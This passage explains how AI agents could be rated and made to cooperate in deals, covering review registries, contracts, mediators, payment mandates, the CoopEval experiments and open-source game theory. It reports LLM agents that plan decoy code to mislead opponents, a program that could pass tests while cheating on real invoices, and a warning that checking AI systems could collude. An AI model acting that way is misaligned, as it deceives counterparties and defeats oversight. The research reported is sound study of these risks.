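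Most registered agents are therefore placeholders, and most of the feedback includes no evidence that the reviewer ever dealt with the agent. The registry doesn't require such evidence, so a review without it isn't necessarily false. Xiong and colleagues therefore also checked whether reviewers on Base had ever sent the kind of payment that agents there commonly use, and found that only 6.2% had.

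The figures for coordinated reviewers are less certain. The researchers traced each reviewer's account to whoever first put money into it, and flagged accounts with a common source. One person running a hundred accounts would produce this pattern, but so might a platform that funds its customers' accounts. Other signs point to automated reviewing. The largest groups gave one agent after another the same scores and labels, and just 76 accounts wrote all the feedback on BNB Smart Chain.

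Manipulating a score is very cheap. The registry prevents owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can do it from a new account. One more top rating would lift the median agent's average above 90 out of 100, and it costs about 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. Scores have almost no upper or lower limit, so a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce the average of the most-rated agent, which has 1,552 ratings, from 99.9 to zero.

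Defenders of the standard can reply that it never recommended a plain average. Its specification warns about fake reviewers and leaves it to users to choose which reviewers to count and to other services to compute better scores. But Xiong and colleagues found that the services for judging reviewers did not yet exist. They recommend that the registry require proof of a payment or task, use medians instead of averages and limit the influence of each principal rather than each account. Their study doesn't show that anyone lost money because of a false score. The sums were also small; the median agent on Base had received about 70 cents.

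### Ratings based on payments

A rating system could use payments instead of reviews. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) tried this with 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, that software agents made between March and August 2026. The researchers did the work at Circle, a company with a commercial interest in such payments.

The method starts from the sellers that a buyer already uses. Suppose buyer B has paid $20 to a data service, and another buyer has paid the same service $5 and a new seller $100. The link through that other buyer adds at most $5 to the new seller's rating for B, because the smallest of the three payments sets the limit. If the new seller invented the other buyer, the $100 was a payment to itself and cost it almost nothing, but it still had to pay the data service $5.

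Two of the three versions of the method relax this limit to make the ratings more informative. For 23.6% of buyers, the top-ranked seller in one of these versions was the one they tried next, compared with 3.7% when sellers were ranked by number of customers. In simulated attacks, a fake seller had to spend about 20% of the target buyer's total spending to succeed, compared with 0.9% under a common method that counts shared customers.

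These tests measure whether the method predicts buyers' choices, but buyers may choose a seller that later cheats them. The method also assumes that the attacker controls none of the sellers that B already uses. A payment shows that someone bought a service, but not whether the service was good.

Even from an accurate rating, firm B cannot tell how much it can safely risk. *AgentValve* (2026) makes this point about ERC-8004, where nothing stops a buyer from staking any sum on a high score. The median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data was one cent. An agent with a perfect record of such payments has shown that it is honest when it has almost nothing to gain by cheating, which is weak evidence that it will pay for an inspection.

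## The view that contracts and third parties can replace the signal

Firm B cannot tell from firm A's good record how much it can safely risk on A. A contract can address this problem because its penalty can grow with the size of the deal. B no longer has to work out what A intends if A would lose more than it would save by breaking its word, or if both firms hand the payments over to a third party.

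### A contract between the two firms

Suppose the firms sign a contract before the payments are due. If only one firm pays for its inspection, the other firm owes it 2. Nothing changes if both pay or neither does.

| | B pays | B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| A pays | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| A does not pay | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

Under the contract, A gets 2 by paying and 1 by not paying, whatever B does, so even an opportunist would pay. A also doesn't need to judge how likely B is to pay. Without the contract, A should walk away unless that likelihood is at least 50%, but with it, A gets 2 even if B breaks its word.

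The contract also covers failures that don't involve dishonesty. If agent B breaks its promise because a colleague told it not to bother, firm A still receives 2. Firm B bears the loss, so it has a reason to fix or replace the agent. Because the contract binds firm B, it still holds if the instance that made the promise no longer exists at the end of the month.

A firm saves 1 by not paying, so any penalty above 1 is enough if enforcement is certain. If a firm that breaks the contract has to pay the penalty t only with probability e, the contract works when

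e × t > 1.

With a penalty of 2, the chance of enforcement must be more than 50%. If the chance is only 25%, the penalty must be more than 4.

### A mediator that acts for both firms

In game theory, a mediator is a third party that players can choose to let decide for them, and that follows a rule published in advance. Suppose a payment service offers to act for the two firms. If both delegate to it, it pays for both inspections. If only one does, it keeps that firm's money in the bank.

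When both delegate to the service, each gets 2. If A acts for itself instead, the service will not pay on B's behalf, so A's payoff falls to 1 if it keeps its money and to 0 if it pays.

Delegating also never leaves A worse off than refusing to pay. If B keeps its money, A gets 1, the same as if A had kept its own. If B unwisely pays without delegating, A gets 3.

An ordinary escrow account could do the same job. Each firm deposits 3 with an escrow agent, who pays the inspector if both deposits arrive by the deadline and returns the money otherwise. The escrow agent must control the payments, because if it only advised both firms to pay, each would still gain by ignoring the advice.

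Neither a contract nor a mediator guarantees cooperation. If A expects B to reject the contract or not use the mediator, A gains nothing by taking part, so there is still an equilibrium in which nobody cooperates.

### Other kinds of commitment device

A commitment device can change what an agent gains by breaking its word, as the contract does, or remove the option to break it, as the mediator does once a firm has handed over its payment. Schelling's general also removes an option when he burns the bridges behind his army, but he does so alone and regardless of what the enemy does. A deposit from firm A would likewise not depend on what firm B does, so it would give B no reason to pay.

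A conditional commitment can solve the dilemma, but it is harder to arrange alone because it means committing to a pattern of behaviour instead of a single act. Parties can sometimes make such commitments separately. Several US states, for example, have each passed a law that gives their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only takes effect once enough states have joined. Together, these laws work like a single agreement. Most conditional commitments, including ordinary contracts, need the consent of everyone involved.

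### What AI agents could use

The simplest option is a legal contract between the principals. An AI agent is not a legal person, so it cannot owe firm B anything, but it can negotiate and accept terms on firm A's behalf. B can then take A to court if A breaks them.

Escrow avoids the need to go to court, because the third party already holds the money. But it ties up both firms' money until the deadline, and the escrow agent will charge a fee. If the fee is more than 1 per firm, the deal is no longer worth making.

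A self-executing contract, often called a smart contract, is a program on a blockchain that holds money and releases it when certain conditions are met. B can read the program before agreeing and check that the money is there. If the program gives firm A no way to take the money back, A cannot escape the deal by changing its agent's instructions.

The program can only act on information that reaches it. It can check whether a payment took place on the same blockchain, but not whether an inspector visited the factory. Someone has to report the visit, and both firms then depend on whoever reports it.

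### What a signed mandate proves

Payment companies are also developing ways for a merchant to check what a user has authorised an agent to buy. One is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google launched with the support of more than 60 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*. Existing payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy". The AP2 website lists three questions that arise when an agent does instead: whether the user authorised the purchase, whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted, and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

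The protocol addresses the first question with mandates, which are signed records of what a user has approved. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* describes two kinds. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy these goods, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay for them. If the user is present, they see and approve the final purchase. Otherwise, they approve limits in advance, and the agent buys within them.

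In the inspection deal, the inspector is the merchant. A manager at firm A could sign an open mandate that lets agent A buy one inspection for at most 3 before the end of the month. The mandate contains the agent's public key, so another agent cannot use it. When the inspector sends a signed offer, agent A signs a closed mandate for that exact purchase. The inspector checks that the purchase meets every limit in the open checkout mandate, and the payment companies do the same for the payment mandate. Signed receipts then record whether they accepted or rejected it.

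The specification treats an LLM agent as a potential attacker, so all checks must run in deterministic code, even if an LLM handles the rest of the conversation. An agent also must not use an open mandate for a second purchase unless it has a receipt showing that the first purchase was rejected.

All this is useful to the inspector, who might otherwise worry that firm A will disown the purchase. It helps firm B much less, because a mandate permits agent A to pay but doesn't oblige it to. A dishonest firm could have its manager sign a mandate, show it to B and let it expire. Because an honest firm could show B the same mandate, B learns no more about A's intentions from it than from the words "I will pay". The mandate does show that the agent has permission to pay, which helps B rule out a promise the agent has no authority to keep.

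The word "intent" in this field can be misleading. Mastercard and Google have developed a standard called Verifiable Intent, which creates a tamper-proof log of agent actions that the user has authorised, according to Google's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*. "Intent" here means the user's intent, and the log shows what the user approved and what the agent did, but not what the agent plans to do next.

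A mandate could become part of a commitment if firm A gave it to someone else to use. For example, both firms could authorise the same mediator to buy the inspections, each on condition that the other had also signed. The AP2 specification lets developers define new types of limit, so such a condition seems possible in principle. But the current version does not cover passing mandates between agents, and it is designed for purchases from merchants and has no provision for promises between two buyers.

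These standards are also at an early stage. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry association known for its work on replacing passwords, announced in April that it had received AP2 from Google and Verifiable Intent from Mastercard. Its working groups, whose leaders include people from OpenAI, Amazon, Mastercard and Visa, will use both as a starting point for common standards. The Alliance said work had begun but gave no date for a finished standard.

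### Whether language models cooperate when they have these options

Contracts and mediators help only if agents recognise a good one and use it. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six model configurations: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points. Every combination of models played every game three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

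The four games included a prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as the inspection deal. They also included a Public Goods game that worked as in Shi and colleagues' experiments, but with three players who each had one point to keep or contribute.

In the Traveler's Dilemma, two sellers each chose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices were equal, both earned that price. Otherwise, the seller with the lower price earned that price plus 2, and the other earned that price minus 2. If both chose 5, each earned 5, but either could have earned 6 by choosing 4 instead. The same reasoning applies at each lower price until both choose 2.

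In the Trust game, the first player decided whether to invest more money with the second, who decided whether to share the returns. Each earned 10 if the first invested and the second shared, and 4 if neither did. If the first invested and the second kept everything, the first earned 0 and the second 20.

The models played each game once without help and then under several mechanisms. Under repetition, they played the same partner again, and each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. Under reputation, they met a new partner in each round and saw what that partner had done in recent games. A fuller version also showed how the partner's earlier partners had behaved, and how the partners before them had behaved.

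For mediation, each model proposed a rule for what the mediator would do at each possible number of delegating players. Each model voted for every proposal it approved of, and the proposal with the most votes won. Each model then chose whether to delegate or act for itself. The models proposed and voted on contracts the same way. A contract attached a payment to each action, such as 2 points from the other player to anyone who cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma, that example gives the same payoffs as the contract between firms A and B. The contract took effect only if every player signed. The researchers cite Jackson and Wilkie (2005), who showed that payments that players promise separately do not lead to cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

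The table rescales average payoffs so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after a simulated selection process that favours better-performing models. The researchers could not run this simulation for reputation.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust | Average | After selection |
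|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | – |
| Reputation with fuller histories | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | – |
| Mediation | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism, all the models except GPT-4o defected almost every time. With contracts, the same models recovered about 80% of what full cooperation would have earned them. The models still acted in their own interest. GPT-5.2, which also played the games, classified the reasons the models gave, and the most common were maximising their own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This supports the central claim for contracts and mediators, that they can produce cooperation between agents with selfish goals.

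The ranking of the mechanisms is less certain than the averages suggest. In the prisoner's dilemma, repetition, mediation and contracts gave similar results. Public Goods is the only game in which contracts did much better than mediation.

In Trust, the first player's investment produces the whole gain, and the second player's choice only determines how they divide it, so the average payoff is the same whether the second player shares or keeps everything. The 0.89 for repetition shows that first players usually invested, but it doesn't measure how often second players shared.

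Contracts also divided the gains unevenly. On the same scale, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14 under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated without payments, while Claude averaged 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues say Claude was sometimes "overly nice" to models that defected. In Public Goods, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, though this figure varied widely. A firm whose agent signs contracts can therefore end up worse off than if it had not taken part, even when the group gains.

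### Why cooperation rose under selection

The selection process represents users who switch to whichever models earn the most. It starts with equal shares of all six configurations and runs for 1,000 steps. In each step, models that earn more than average against the current population become more common, and the others become rarer. No model learns or changes its behaviour.

Without a mechanism, selection removes the remaining cooperators. GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games, so the other models exploited it and it died out. The average payoff fell from 0.07 to 0.02.

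With a mediator, the models that cooperate do better. Claude and both versions of Gemini averaged more than 0.85, while GPT-4o averaged only 0.24, partly because it often failed to delegate. As the weaker models disappear, the rest nearly always meet partners that also delegate, and the average rises to 1.00. Something similar happens with contracts and repetition.

This is encouraging, because competition might have favoured agents that find ways around the rules. But the process could select only from the six configurations in the experiment. None of them was built to exploit a mediator or a badly written contract, though a firm that wanted to cheat might build an agent that was. The researchers list agents built for a particular purpose as a subject for future work.

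### Why equally sound mechanisms differ

Tewolde and colleagues prove that all the mechanisms can work in theory. If some combination of actions would leave every player better off than an equilibrium of the original game, then adding either mediation or contracts gives a game that has an equilibrium with those better payoffs. The same is true of repetition and reputation with full histories if another round is likely enough. The 80% chance of another round was more than enough for these games.

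But the proof shows only that a cooperative equilibrium exists. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium under every mechanism, and the theorem does not establish which equilibrium the players will reach. That depends partly on how much each player has to work out about the others.

A good contract requires the least of the players, because once everyone has signed, each can cooperate without predicting what the others will do. Of the contracts that models proposed, 94% in Public Goods and 81% in the prisoner's dilemma made cooperating at least as good as defecting, whatever the other players did. Even if some models propose bad contracts, one good proposal is enough if the others vote for it and sign.

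Under mediation, each agent must still decide after the vote whether to delegate. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was its best choice but chose at random anyway, to "stay unpredictable". This explains why mediation did worse than contracts in the mixed population but equally well once selection had removed the weaker models.

Repetition encourages cooperation only if each player expects the others to reciprocate. Several models defected in the first round of Public Goods and the Traveler's Dilemma, which gave their partners a reason to retaliate.

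Reputation is even harder to use, because an agent has to judge a stranger from games with other strangers. The models did this badly. They cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, so a good record did not bring the cooperation it was supposed to. They defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners that had just defected.

The models cooperated less when they were given fuller histories, perhaps because they could not use such long records. In theory, fuller histories should help, because they let an agent distinguish a cheat from someone who withheld cooperation from a cheat. The models also cooperated less when future rounds were more likely. In the prisoner's dilemma with the shorter histories, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% lowered the scaled average from 0.54 to 0.32. The theory predicts the opposite, so the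 models were probably not weighing future losses in the way reputation requires.

Contracts helped less than the simpler form of reputation in the study's stag hunt, where the players only need to coordinate on the better of two equilibria. The average payoff was 3.67 points without a mechanism, 4.33 with contracts and 4.96 with reputation. GPT-4o and Qwen did especially badly with contracts. Having to draw up payments may only confuse weaker models when they could simply agree to cooperate.

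### When enforcement is imperfect

In the experiment, contracts always took effect as written, and mediators always followed their published rule. The game recorded every action correctly, and no player could run out of money or refuse to hand over points. The results therefore show how well models choose and use arrangements that never fail. This reliability favours contracts and mediation over repetition, which needs no outside enforcer and did almost as well in the prisoner's dilemma.

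Outside the experiment, someone has to enforce the terms. If firm A would have to spend 2.5 on lawyers to recover 2, it will not sue. Firm B can work this out, so the contract does not deter it from breaking the terms. Small deals are especially hard to protect this way, since nobody will go to court over one cent, the median payment in Ramji and colleagues' data.

Escrow or a mediator reduces this problem, but the firms must then trust the third party. That may be easier than trusting each other, since one payment service can handle thousands of deals and would lose a lot of business if it cheated. The firms could also run the mediator in a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that isolates a program from the machine's owner.

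An enforcer also has to know what happened. A court can easily establish whether a firm paid the inspector, but it is harder to establish whether the firm hid a faulty machine before the inspection. If the court discovered this only 10% of the time and the penalty were the only deterrent, the penalty would have to be more than ten times what the firm saved by hiding the machine. The firm might not be able to pay that much, and a penalty that large would do serious damage if the court imposed it by mistake.

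The terms may also leave something out. Suppose the contract says that each firm must pay for "an inspection", and firm A orders the cheapest one available, which finds nothing. A has followed the wording but defeated the purpose of the deal. The games in *CoopEval* have two to four actions, so a contract can attach a payment to each, but a real agreement cannot list everything a firm might do. A court can consider what the parties meant, while a self-executing contract runs as written. Where the terms are incomplete, B again has to rely on A's intentions.

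Finally, the firms may disagree about who is liable. Firm A could claim that its agent had no authority to accept a penalty of 2, or that someone had tampered with the agent. It could also blame the developer of the model or the company that processed the payment. AP2's mandates and receipts would provide evidence of what a user approved and what each party saw, but the specification leaves others to resolve disputes. If it is unclear who must pay, firm B cannot count on receiving the 2 that was supposed to make the deal safe.

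## The view that agents should be able to read each other's programs

A contract needs an outsider to enforce it, and its terms may be incomplete. AI agents have another option because they are programs, and a program can contain the terms of a deal. Firm A could submit a program that pays for its inspection if firm B's program will pay for the other one. If B can read that program, it can check the condition instead of taking A's word for it. Researchers call the study of such deals open-source game theory, after software whose code anyone may read.

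### Choosing a program instead of an action

The idea that agents should be able to read each other's programs grew out of an old argument about the prisoner's dilemma, which *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) traces to Anatol Rapoport. In the 1960s, Rapoport argued that two players who know each other to be rational should both cooperate. J. V. Howard later compared such players to two good students who work out the same sum and must get the same answer. If B will decide whatever A decides, A is choosing between a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The argument is controversial because two players who merely resemble each other may decide differently.

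In the 1980s, Howard and R. Preston McAfee each replaced this assumption with something a player can check. Each player submits a program, and each program receives the other's text before it chooses an action. Moshe Tennenholtz reproduced their result in 2004 and described it as a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by changing programs if the other player did not.

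Suppose firms A and B each upload a program to a payment service by noon and cannot change it after that. The service gives each program the text of the other, runs both and makes the payments they order. The payoffs are the same as before, but firm A now chooses a rule for when to pay, and B's program can react to that rule. In the original deal, A could keep its money without affecting B's decision, but now a program that keeps A's money can cause B's program to keep B's money too. This assumes that the text each program receives is the code the other firm's program runs.

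### A program that pays only an exact copy of itself

The program that Howard, McAfee and Tennenholtz described compares the other program's text with its own. It pays if the two are identical, character for character, and otherwise keeps the money. (A program can obtain its own text through a standard programming trick known as quining.)

If both firms submit this program, both pay and each ends with 2. If firm A submits anything else, B's program finds a difference and does not pay, so A ends with 1 if it keeps its money and 0 if it pays. The same is true for B, so each firm does best to submit this program if the other does.

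*Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) describes this equilibrium as highly fragile. Suppose a programmer at firm A adds the comment "approved by finance", a note for human readers that the computer ignores. The program still does the same thing, but its text no longer matches B's, so both programs refuse to pay and each firm ends with 1 instead of 2.

Two firms could avoid this by agreeing on a file in advance, as they would agree on the wording of a contract. Agreeing would be harder in a large market, where firms update their software at different times and often deal with strangers. Barasz and colleagues expect such programs to split into cliques that don't cooperate with one another. A list of acceptable programs would help a little, but someone would have to choose the programs in advance.

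### A program that looks for a proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could decide whether to cooperate with a program it had never encountered. Their FairBot pays if it can prove, from the other program's text, that the other program will pay, and otherwise keeps the money. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a version that looks only for proofs up to a certain length. They think the same ideas could apply to companies that read each other's bylaws.

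A formal proof is a string of symbols in which each line follows from earlier lines or from fixed axioms, so a computer can check it. Critch and colleagues' program goes through all strings of up to k characters in alphabetical order and checks whether any is a proof that the other program pays.

The limit k can decide the outcome. Critch and colleagues also describe a more lenient program, which pays unless it can prove that the other program won't. Suppose it meets a program that never pays. With a limit of 10 characters, the lenient program has no room to prove this, so it pays and its firm ends with 0. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, is more than enough for the proof.

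Nobody can exploit FairBot if its axioms are sound. It pays only after finding a proof that the other program will pay, and anything proved from sound axioms is true. A firm facing FairBot therefore can't get 3. It can get at most 2, by submitting a program that provably pays.

The outcome is less obvious when two FairBots meet. Each program pays only if it finds a proof that the other pays, so each decision seems to depend on the other. It would be consistent for both to pay, but also for neither to pay.

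A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 settles the question. For any statement P, if the axioms prove "if P has a proof, then P is true", they also prove P. Let P be "both programs pay". If P had a proof, each program's search would find a proof that the other program pays, so both would pay and P would be true. The axioms can prove this from the programs' code alone, without establishing whether P has a proof. By Löb's theorem, P therefore does have a proof, so both searches succeed and both programs pay.

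The theorem may look like a trick, but the reasoning behind it is short:

1. Let L be the sentence "if L has a proof, then both programs pay". Logicians can construct such self-referring sentences by much the same method that gives a program its own text.
2. Suppose L has a proof. Then we can prove L, and we can also prove that L has a proof. Together these prove that both programs pay.
3. If there is a proof that both programs pay, both searches succeed, so both programs do pay.
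4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if L has a proof, both programs pay. But that is L itself, so we have just proved L.
5. Since L has a proof, both programs pay.

Each program searches for a finite proof about both programs and finds one if the limit on proof length is high enough, so neither has to wait for the other to decide.

The result depends on what the programs do when they find no proof. If two of the lenient programs meet, the same reasoning applies with "neither program pays" as P, so both refuse. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) works out what happens when a lenient program meets a FairBot with the same length limit. Swapping "pays" and "does not pay" throughout a valid proof gives another valid proof of the same length. The same swap turns FairBot into the lenient program, so the two must do opposite things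 when they meet. FairBot never pays a program that refuses, so the lenient program pays and FairBot does not.

A firm that chose the lenient program as a gesture of good faith would therefore get 0 against FairBot and 1 against another lenient program. If it submitted FairBot instead, it would get 2 and 3 respectively. Critch and colleagues had left open what happens when the two programs meet. Duclaux and colleagues also found that one of Critch and colleagues' worked examples was wrong, which shows that even specialists can misjudge what a few lines of such code will do.

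FairBot is much less fragile than the exact-copy program. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers used different programming languages or one of them added a comment.

FairBot also pays a program that always pays, although it could get 3 by refusing. Barasz and colleagues consider this a weakness and propose PrudentBot, which pays only if it can prove both that the other program will pay it and that the other program would refuse to pay one that never pays. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot but takes advantage of any program that always pays. This is an improvement if the firm only wants the highest payoff. But if the firm's agent has promised to pay, PrudentBot would make it break that promise whenever the other program always pays.

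The main obstacle to both programs is practical. An alphabet of 30 symbols gives about 10^148 strings of 100 characters, more than any computer could check. Critch and colleagues expect their results to hold for software that searches more efficiently. But *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what a large neural network will do.

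### A program that runs the other program

A program can also predict what another program will do by running it. In the simplest version, agent A's program runs agent B's and copies the result. But if B's program does the same, each run starts another, and neither program ever finishes.

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, uses randomness to keep two programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would act against it and does the same.

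Suppose both firms submit this program with ε = 0.1. A's program has a 10% chance of paying at once. Otherwise it runs B's program, which also has a 10% chance of paying at once and otherwise runs A's again. The chance that the chain is still going after n runs is 0.9ⁿ, which is about 0.5% after 50 runs and approaches zero as n grows. So the chain eventually ends, after 1/ε = 10 runs on average. The last program in the chain pays, and each earlier program copies the one it ran, so A's original program pays too. B's program pays for the same reason.

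Now suppose A submits a program that never pays. With probability ε, B's program pays outright and A gets 3. Otherwise B's program runs A's, copies its refusal, and A gets 1. On average A gets

3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε.

A would get 2 by submitting the same program as B, so it gains nothing by refusing to pay as long as ε is at most one half. Paying only some of the time does not help either. If A's program pays with probability p, A's expected payoff is 1 + 2ε + (1 − 2ε)p, which is highest when A always pays if ε is below one half.

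Oesterheld compares the program to a version of tit-for-tat that starts by cooperating, except that the program only simulates the earlier rounds. The chance of another simulated round, 1 − ε, plays the same role as δ, the chance of another deal between firms that meet repeatedly. Both must be at least one half.

The table compares the three designs, with ε = 0.1 and a length limit high enough for FairBot to find its proofs. The payoff of the program named on the left comes first.

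| | Exact copy | Same program, written differently | Always pays | Never pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact-copy program | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |
| FairBot | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 |
| Oesterheld's program | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0.9, 1.2 |

Only Oesterheld's program loses anything to a program that never pays. A smaller ε reduces the loss but makes the chain longer. With ε = 0.01, the firm gets 0.99 instead of 0.9, but a decision takes 100 runs on average when two such programs meet. This could take a lot of computing if each run involves an LLM. According to Critch and colleagues, Oesterheld argues that simulation still takes less computing than searching for proofs. They reply that a proof search can be faster if it first tries the hypotheses that would resolve the circle.

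Firms would not all have to choose the same design. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that Oesterheld's program and FairBot also cooperate with each other in equilibrium.

The method is harder to extend to three firms. A's program would have to run both B's and C's, and each of those would have to run two more. Cooper and colleagues calculate that each run starts an average of 2 − 2ε new ones. If ε is below one half, that average is more than one, so the number of runs can grow without end.

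A's program could instead run one of the others at random, but then it might not be clear whom to punish. If B's program refuses in the simulation, B may be cheating, or B's program may be punishing C because it found that C's program refuses. Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers, which determines how many rounds are simulated. Each program passes on a shortened list to the programs it runs, so they have fewer rounds left to simulate and the process must stop. Each program can then check the whole simulated history to see which program refused first.

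### When agents see only part of a program

Firms rarely show one another everything about their software. Duclaux and colleagues give two examples that are more realistic. B might be able to query A's model without seeing its internal workings, or B might know only that both agents run on models from the same family.

Suppose firm A lets B run a copy of agent A as often as it likes. These tests help B only if the copy behaves as the original will in the deal. If agent A can tell a test invoice from a real one, firm A can use a program that pays the test invoices and ignores the real one, and B's tests won't reveal this. Duclaux and colleagues prove a more general result. If each player can change what its program does without changing what the other observes, the only equilibrium outcomes are those of the original game, so both players defect in a prisoner's dilemma. Oesterheld's design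 avoids this problem because the simulated program receives the same input as the real one and so cannot tell that it is being simulated.

B might instead see only a score for how similar the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues credit Oesterheld and others (2023) with studying games of this kind. If B's program pays only when the score is high, firm A has a reason to keep its program similar to B's. This works like a looser version of the exact-copy test, which the programs can still pass if one has an added comment. But the score has to reflect the differences that matter, because changing "pay" to "do not pay" in one line leaves the two texts nearly identical.

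Duclaux and colleagues also measured how much information cooperation requires. They chose eight simple programs, including FairBot, the lenient program, one that always cooperates and one that always defects, and had them play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player got 2 if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 3 and the cooperator got −1.

Each program received the probability that it was facing each of the eight programs, instead of the other program's text. It cooperated if the programs it would cooperate with had a combined probability of at least α, a threshold the researchers call its caution. For example, if the combined probability was 0.6, the program would cooperate with an α of 0.5 but not with an α of 0.8.

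The researchers then varied the transparency, t, which is the share of uncertainty about the other program's identity that a signal removes. It ranges from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the other program exactly. Some signals were behavioural, so programs that acted alike were hard to tell apart. Others were syntactic, so programs with similar code were hard to tell apart.

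With a caution of 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium once t reached 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones. With a caution of 0.8 and behavioural signals, every equilibrium was mutual defection at t = 0.47, and full cooperation first appeared at 0.48. Programs that required certainty needed full transparency. In simulations where the more successful programs became more common, every population ended up cooperating fully when t was at or above the threshold, and none did when it was below.

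The exact thresholds are a poor guide to real agents, because every program had the list of eight and a firm that wanted to cheat could write a ninth. The researchers also gave all the programs the same level of caution, although a firm would choose its own. The sharp threshold also depends on an assumed answer to an unsolved problem in logic, which determines the results of two pairings. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appeared at high transparency, but not at a single threshold. The more general finding is that agents may be able to cooperate without seeing everything, but need to see more if they tolerate less doubt. Duclaux and colleagues present this partly as a warning, because AI systems that are supposed to check one another could use the same information to collude.

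### Language models as readers and writers of programs

LLMs can read and write code, so researchers can now test these ideas with agents that design their own programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested how well models predict a program's behavior. They used 239 programs, averaging 76 lines each, from a public library of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. For each one, a model had to predict whether the program would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated.

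In a second version, the researchers removed the comments and disguised the names of the strategies. In a third version, they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string. The table shows how often some of the models predicted correctly.

| Model | Original code | Comments removed, strategies renamed | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
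| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o mini, reasoning step by step | 80.1% | 78.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, answering at once | 49.4% | 46.5% | 46.5% |

The best models were almost as accurate without the names, so they must have relied mostly on the logic of the code. Programs that made random choices were harder to predict. Newer models would probably do better.

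A reading that is right 88% of the time would be very useful in the inspection deal. Suppose that 40% of programs will pay, and that agent B correctly identifies 88% of these but also expects payment from 12% of the others. If B expects A's program to pay, the chance that it will is

0.4 × 0.88 / (0.4 × 0.88 + 0.6 × 0.12) ≈ 0.83.

Paying is then worth about 1.66 to B, compared with 1 for walking away. These rates give an odds ratio of about 54, compared with 2.19 for people who had talked to their partners. But the 239 programs were not written to deceive a reader, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report only overall accuracy, so the model might make more of the mistakes that would cost B money.

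The researchers next had agents running on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play against each other. In each match, the programs received each other's current code and played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. The agents then saw the results and the opponent's code, and wrote new programs for the next match. Each pair played ten matches. The researchers repeated the experiment with the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player earns 1 point for taking any coin, but taking one of the opponent's colour makes the opponent lose 2.

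Some agents had instructions only to maximise their score. Others had to do so as cooperatively as possible and without deception, and a third group could mislead the opponent whenever this helped them. The cooperative agents mostly wrote programs that defended against the opponent's last strategy, and they sometimes copied it. The deceptive agents tried to exploit weaknesses more often than the others did, and only they regularly wrote feints, programs designed mainly to mislead. GPT-4o made these classifications after reading each agent's private description of its strategy, so an opponent who saw only the code might have missed some feints.

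Deception brought little benefit, since the deceptive agents did not score much higher than their opponents. All three groups generally did best against the cooperative agents, which lost a moderate amount to the other two groups.

In one Coin Game, a deceptive agent noticed that its opponent always followed the same simple rule. It planned to predict the opponent's next move and hide that it was doing so. The plan included a decoy function that looked like a simple rule, and a comment describing the program as a "slightly improved greedy heuristic". But the program it submitted contained neither. (The coding instructions prohibited comments.) Anyone who traced the program step by step could see that it predicted the opponent's moves.

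The code that determines a program's actions can show how the program will act, at least to a reader who can follow it. Comments and function names do not affect those actions, so they do not bind the agent.

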